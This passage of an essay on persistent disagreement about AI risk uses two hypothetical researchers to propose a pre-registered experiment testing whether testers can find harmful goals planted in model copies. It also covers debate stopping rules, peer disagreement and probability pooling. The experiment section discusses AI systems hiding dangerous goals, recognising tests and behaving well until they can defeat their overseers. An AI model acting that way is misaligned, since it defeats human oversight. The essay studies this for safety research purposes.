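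| Chance of a failure | 38% | 6% |
| Systems will be able to hide a dangerous goal, now | 60% | 2% |
| After a failure | 95% | 20% |
| After a pass | 39% | 0.9% |
| Catastrophe, now | 20% | 0.12% |
| After a failure | 30% | 1.0% |
| After a pass | 14% | 0.06% |

Both predict a pass. Ruth is much less sure, but even she thinks today's models may be too weak to do what later ones will. By the forecasting study's measure, the test would reduce their expected disagreement by about 24%, compared with about 5% for the median pair on the best question in that study. Real opponents would probably find it harder to agree on the 60% and the 5%.

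They also register what each result would mean. A failure would mean that competent testers using current methods can miss a harmful goal in this model through three rounds of repair. Anton chose the testers, so he agrees not to dismiss a failure by calling them incompetent. Ruth agrees not to cite a failure as evidence that training produces such goals by accident, because the laboratory put these goals in deliberately.

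A pass would mean that the testers can find this kind of goal in this model and remove it. Ruth can't argue afterwards that the copies recognised the final jobs as a test, because she accepted beforehand that using real requests disguises it well enough. Anton agrees not to claim that a pass covers goals that arise by accident, which might be harder to find because nobody knows what to look for. If something happens that neither of them foresaw, the arbiter decides whether the result will still count before anyone sees it.

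### Systems that don't exist yet

Ruth may still object that the experiment uses the wrong systems. A far more capable model might see through a disguise that fools a present one, or behave well for years until it had a real opportunity. Anton can make a similar objection to a failure, since testers' tools will also improve. The consciousness researchers had a comparable problem because they couldn't directly test the mathematical core of either theory. They tested what each theory's supporters said about particular brain regions, and acknowledged that supporters could revise those claims and keep the core.

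A test on present systems can provide evidence about much more capable ones, though the objection is correct that it can't settle what they will do. The 60% and the 5% already allow for how different later systems may be. If Ruth thought present models gave no evidence about later ones, neither result could change her view, and she couldn't cite a failure in support of it. She can consistently say, as she does in the table, that a pass would reassure her only a little while a failure would worry her a lot.

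Anton and Ruth could learn more by repeating the test on each new generation of models, with the testers using the best methods then available. Suppose the testers miss one harmful copy in the first generation, three in the second and eight in the third. Anton should find this more worrying than a single failure, because it suggests that models' ability to hide is improving faster than testers' ability to catch them. If the number of misses fell instead, Ruth should be more reassured than by a single pass. They can register both interpretations before the first test.

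A trend found in weaker systems may still not hold in more capable ones. Ruth may believe that a system's behaviour would change abruptly once it could defeat the people overseeing it, because until then it would gain nothing by acting on its goal. Tests on weaker systems can't show whether this would happen, and nobody could safely test a system that capable. If that belief accounts for most of her 60%, the 5% and 60% she agreed to are wrong, and she and Anton should find this out before the laboratory trains the 40 copies.

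## When to stop arguing, and how to decide while disagreement lasts

Ruth and Anton's experiment would need months and a laboratory, and by their own figures it would remove only about a quarter of their expected disagreement. They could keep meeting in the meantime, but whether they should depends on what another meeting is likely to achieve. One of the frankest accounts of such meetings comes from someone who gave them up.

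### Two hundred hours

In 2014, Nate Soares, now president of MIRI, hoped that people who disagreed about AI could sit in a room together until they agreed. He later estimated how long he had spent trying to converge with people whose views were far from his: about 100 hours with Paul Christiano, 40 with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson. All but Christiano worked at Open Philanthropy. Soares kept no records and warned that the figures were very rough, and that his time with Christiano could have been anywhere from 50 to 200 hours.

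Soares tried plain argument, facilitated discussion, slow exchanges in writing and live written debate, and thought none of them noticeably sped up convergence. He stopped trying around 2017. He considered Christiano one of the field's most impressive researchers, and Christiano had worked hard to understand MIRI's views. If the two of them couldn't converge much, Soares reasoned, another hour with somebody who knew those views less well would probably achieve less. He added that Christiano should seriously consider whether Soares was the entrenched one.

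Soares still recommends writing arguments down. He thinks an argument made for a particular opponent with a very different worldview won't convince that opponent, but might convince bystanders.

His experience is weak evidence about methods. He didn't try different formats on similar pairs of people, and he reported no probabilities from before and after, so he could easily have missed a small effect. The list also overrepresents failures, because it includes only the people he spent longest on and would leave out anyone he persuaded in an afternoon.

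One reader asked how many of the hours were spent using double crux, the search for a claim on which both people's views depend. Soares's list of formats doesn't include it. The same reader asked whether he had arranged breaks of several days, so that either person could change their mind without losing face. Another reader was surprised that the totals were so low. They add up to 205 hours, about five working weeks over several years, on a question that everyone involved considered extremely important. A defender replied that other people at MIRI had also spent many hours, and that spending a thousand hours on one person would take up much of a year's research.

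The 22-person forecasting study supports Soares better than his own figures do, because it recorded probabilities before and after and still found little movement.

Soares also grants that people with entrenched views can shift a little when they talk to other schools of thought, and that these small shifts may add up. So he concludes only that Ruth and Anton should stop expecting a meeting to end in agreement. They may still want to meet to find the weak points in their own arguments.

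### Whether bystanders are easier to persuade

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that bears on the claim about bystanders. On 11 March 2026, Soares argued at Harvard for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

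Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change in points |
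|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People also became more confident in their answers, especially those who had known little about the subject.

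Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 gave a higher one. Kestin and Soares give this a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 against the hypothesis that movements up and down were equally likely. They compared that hypothesis with the rate that best fitted their data, which they could only know afterwards, so the ratio overstates the case for the alternative. It's still good evidence that something raised people's answers, but it doesn't identify the cause. The arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after an hour with an advocate. The study had no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and nobody asked the attendees again weeks later.

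As Soares would expect, newcomers moved most and no self-described expert moved towards him. But the experts weren't his opponents. All the groups gave similar answers before the event, so the experts probably started near 50% too, far above the sceptics in the forecasting study. The event therefore doesn't show whether an argument aimed at an opponent persuades onlookers while leaving the opponent unmoved. Testing that would take an event with a committed opponent on stage, and ideally a second, randomly chosen audience that heard only the opponent. If that audience moved just as far in the other direction, newcomers would simply be agreeing with whoever they had heard.

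### A rule for stopping

Ruth and Anton can decide when to stop by keeping track of what each round gives them. After each meeting, both write down whether the other person offered any of these:

1. A new premise that would affect their view if it were true.
2. A new answer to one of their reasons for rejecting something.
3. A testable difference, meaning an event or experiment for which the two expect different results and which would change at least one person's mind.

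If two meetings in a row produce none of these for either person, they stop trying to convince each other. The listener keeps the list because speakers easily mistake a longer version of an old argument for a new one. A stubborn listener could write "nothing" every time, so either person may ask an outsider to check the last two meetings.

Suppose Ruth states her hidden premise at the first meeting, that training often gives systems goals their engineers didn't choose. At the second, Anton answers that companies lose money when their products misbehave and will therefore retrain them. At the third, they discover that she gives a 60% chance that systems will be able to hide dangerous goals and he gives 2%. They spend the fourth and fifth meetings repeating the premise and the answer, so they stop under this rule, which would also have ended their original argument years ago.

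A time limit also helps. The researchers could agree on ten hours in advance and extend the limit only if the recent lists aren't empty. They should also write down what would make them resume the argument, such as a new generation of models or the result of their experiment.

Nobody has tested this rule, and two meetings is a guess. A pair who make slow progress might stop too early, although a written condition for resuming limits the damage. If newcomers are following the argument, the pair may want to continue for their benefit.

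### What to believe in the meantime

When Ruth and Anton stop arguing, each still knows that a capable, well-informed person disagrees with them. Philosophers have argued about whether this alone should change Ruth's and Anton's probabilities. To keep the question simple, they usually consider "epistemic peers", people who are equally well placed to judge the matter.

Conciliatory philosophers think peers who disagree should each move towards the other's view. The strictest hold the equal weight view, under which a peer's opinion counts exactly as much as one's own. If one person thinks a claim is 70% likely and the other thinks it is 30% likely, both should move to 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from David Christensen, in which five friends split a restaurant bill. Christensen works out in his head that each owes $43, but a friend who has been right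 just as often gets $45. Christensen can't reasonably remain confident of $43 merely because it was his own answer.

Adam Elga, another defender of equal weight, gives what seems to be the best argument for it. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and disagree about the winner in 100 of them, and nobody tells you the results. You had no reason beforehand to think either of you was the better judge. If you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right each time, you would expect to be right about 70 of the 100. You could then conclude that you were the better judge without checking any of the results. That is absurd, so it can't be reasonable to be 70% sure each time.

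Steadfast philosophers think a person can reasonably keep their original view. Some of them appeal to insights that a person can't put into words, but the opponent may have such insights too. Thomas Kelly has a better argument. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one peer misreads it as supporting 70% and the other 90%. They share their estimates and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable figure for both, although both have misread the evidence. Kelly concludes that the original evidence must still count. He once went further and argued that two peers' opposing opinions cancel out, so the one who read the evidence correctly needn't change their view at all.

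Defenders of equal weight reply that the agreement of two competent people is also evidence, even when both are wrong. A logician who has made a subtle mistake in a proof can reasonably trust the proof after a capable colleague has checked it and found no error.

Kelly seems right that the evidence doesn't disappear when someone disagrees about it. But his earlier argument is hard to use, because Ruth and Anton each believe they read the evidence correctly. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* illustrates this difficulty with two peers, Jack and Jill, who each conclude that the other must have reasoned badly. Nobody can tell which of them is rational without first finding out which is right.

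Ruth might say that Anton isn't her peer. Elga allows this when two people also disagree about many connected questions. Two friends who disagree about abortion, for instance, probably also disagree about souls and rights, so each already thinks the other has made many mistakes. Equal weight then doesn't require either to move halfway toward the other's view. Ruth could say that Anton has been wrong about testing, deception and corporate incentives. But he can say the same of her, and if everyone reasons this way, they will mostly listen to people who already agree with them.

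The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that exact peers are rare, but suggests that when there is no good reason to think either party is better placed, as is often the case, the disagreement should be treated like one between exact peers. This seems to describe Ruth and Anton. A record of accurate forecasts could have been an independent reason to trust one of them more, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over the first few years had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. Both should therefore move some way toward the other's view, and probably further than they would like.

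Many capable philosophers reject conciliation, so by its own standard its supporters should apparently become less confident in it. This gives them a reason to hold the view tentatively, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

Ruth can keep two figures. One is 20%, her own reading of the evidence, which she uses to choose her research, since a field learns more when people pursue different ideas. The other takes Anton's opinion into account, and she uses it for decisions that affect other people. If somebody wants to combine opinions, she should give the 20%, because the other figure would count Anton twice. For example, if she had already moved to 10% because of Anton, a panel that averaged her 10% with his 0.12% would get about 5%.

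### Two ways to split the difference

Suppose Ruth and Anton decide to meet halfway. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. They could instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

Odds of 0.017 correspond to a probability of about 1.7%, roughly a sixth of the other answer. The philosophers' usual example of 70% and 30% does not show this difference, because both methods give 50%.

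| | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 20%, Anton at 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Anton at 0.0001% instead | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| Original figures combined, then updated on evidence of 10 to 1 | 53% | 15% |
| Each updates on the same evidence, then they combine | 36% | 15% |

The last two rows show the main theoretical argument for the geometric mean. If Ruth and Anton agree about the strength of new evidence, they should get the same result whether they combine their opinions before or after taking it into account. They do with the geometric mean, but not with a simple average. Supporters also cite two large comparisons on real forecasts, in which the geometric mean did better than the average and the median. Those comparisons could only use questions whose answers are now known, so they are weaker evidence for using the geometric mean when two opponents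 disagree about 2100.

The second row shows the main danger of the geometric mean. Few people can tell very small probabilities apart, yet Anton can reduce the geometric mean from 1.7% to 0.05% by making his tiny probability much smaller, which hardly changes the average.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* takes the other side. In its example, someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 3.2%, while averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. Averaging is right if exactly one expert has the correct figure and the listener thinks each is equally likely to have it. Suppose two mechanics inspect a car, and one gives the brakes a 20% chance of failing on tonight's drive while the other gives 0.12%. If one of them is right and the owner can't tell which, she faces a risk of about 10%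 and should take the bus.

Someone who averages for this reason can also avoid the problem with the order of updating by adjusting the weights. Ruth's view made the new evidence more probable than Anton's did, so her weight should rise from 50% to about 73%. The combined figure is then 53% in either order.

Averaging seems to suit Ruth and Anton better, because they hold rival accounts of how AI systems acquire goals, and neither may believe an account halfway between the two. The geometric mean suits people who share an account and each have a rough estimate. Choosing between the methods is a judgment, though, and Ruth or Anton could be tempted to pick whichever gives the answer closer to their own. They should choose the method before they exchange figures.

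### Agreeing on what to do

Ruth and Anton may not need a combined figure. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much two groups with very different expectations about AI could agree on without one. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague, who helped write the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, also widely read, which predicts gradual change of the kind that electricity and the internet brought.

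Nicholas Carlini brought the six contributors together, according to a note accompanying the statement in the magazine Asterisk. He spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 with Kapoor and one member of the *AI 2027* group. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft from his conversations with the others, and the other five revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

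The statement lists eleven points of agreement, some of which are forecasts. The contributors all expect AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They all think "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, probably won't arrive before 2029. They also agree that if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade, the results wouldn't be normal.

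Others concern what people should do now:

- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and don't rely on alignment as the last line of defence.
- Keep AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres.
- Require companies to disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test their systems, and protect whistleblowers.
- Build enough technical expertise in government to follow the industry.
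- Watch for any attempt to improve AI very rapidly in secret.

They left the larger questions open, and the statement gives no probability of catastrophe. At the time, the three *AI 2027* contributors had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The groups disagree about whether high benchmark scores mean that AI will soon be able to automate research, and whether AI that improves itself would accelerate rapidly or run into limits in the outside world. The *AI 2027* group thinks that solving alignment is essential because other controls will fail once AI is far more capable than people. Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in those controls.

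People can agree on an action in this way because most actions don't require an exact probability. Suppose an independent audit is worth its cost if the risk of catastrophe is above 0.05%, a year's delay is worth it above 5%, and a permanent ban above 50% (invented figures). Ruth puts the risk at 20% and Anton puts it at 0.12%, so both support the audit and oppose the ban, and they disagree only about the delay. Combining their estimates wouldn't settle that disagreement, because the average, 10%, supports a delay, while the geometric mean of their odds, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%, doesn't.

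They may also support the same measure for different reasons. Kapoor and colleagues think transparency would help even if AI never improves itself. Ruth might want audits because she fears hidden goals, while Anton might want them because they catch ordinary faults.

The same arithmetic shows the limits of the 2025 statement. Most of its recommendations require little sacrifice compared with a long delay, and it doesn't say what governments should do if they discover a secret project. The shared forecasts also don't help anyone choose between the two groups. If both expected AI to do very well on benchmarks, a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely favors either group. The contributors said they were still working on measurements that would distinguish their two futures.

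In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start from conditions that people might accept whatever they expect from AI. They argue that humanity needs arrangements that let people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build those arrangements. People can agree on such broad aims more easily than on how likely a particular outcome is, but they still have to agree on specific measures.

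If Ruth and Anton's laboratory has to decide on Friday whether to release its system, they can each list the measures they would accept and adopt those on both lists. They might agree to an outside audit and a reversible first release to a few customers. Someone has to have the authority to decide anything still in dispute, such as a year's delay. That person should record both probabilities, the reason for the decision and the result that would reopen it.
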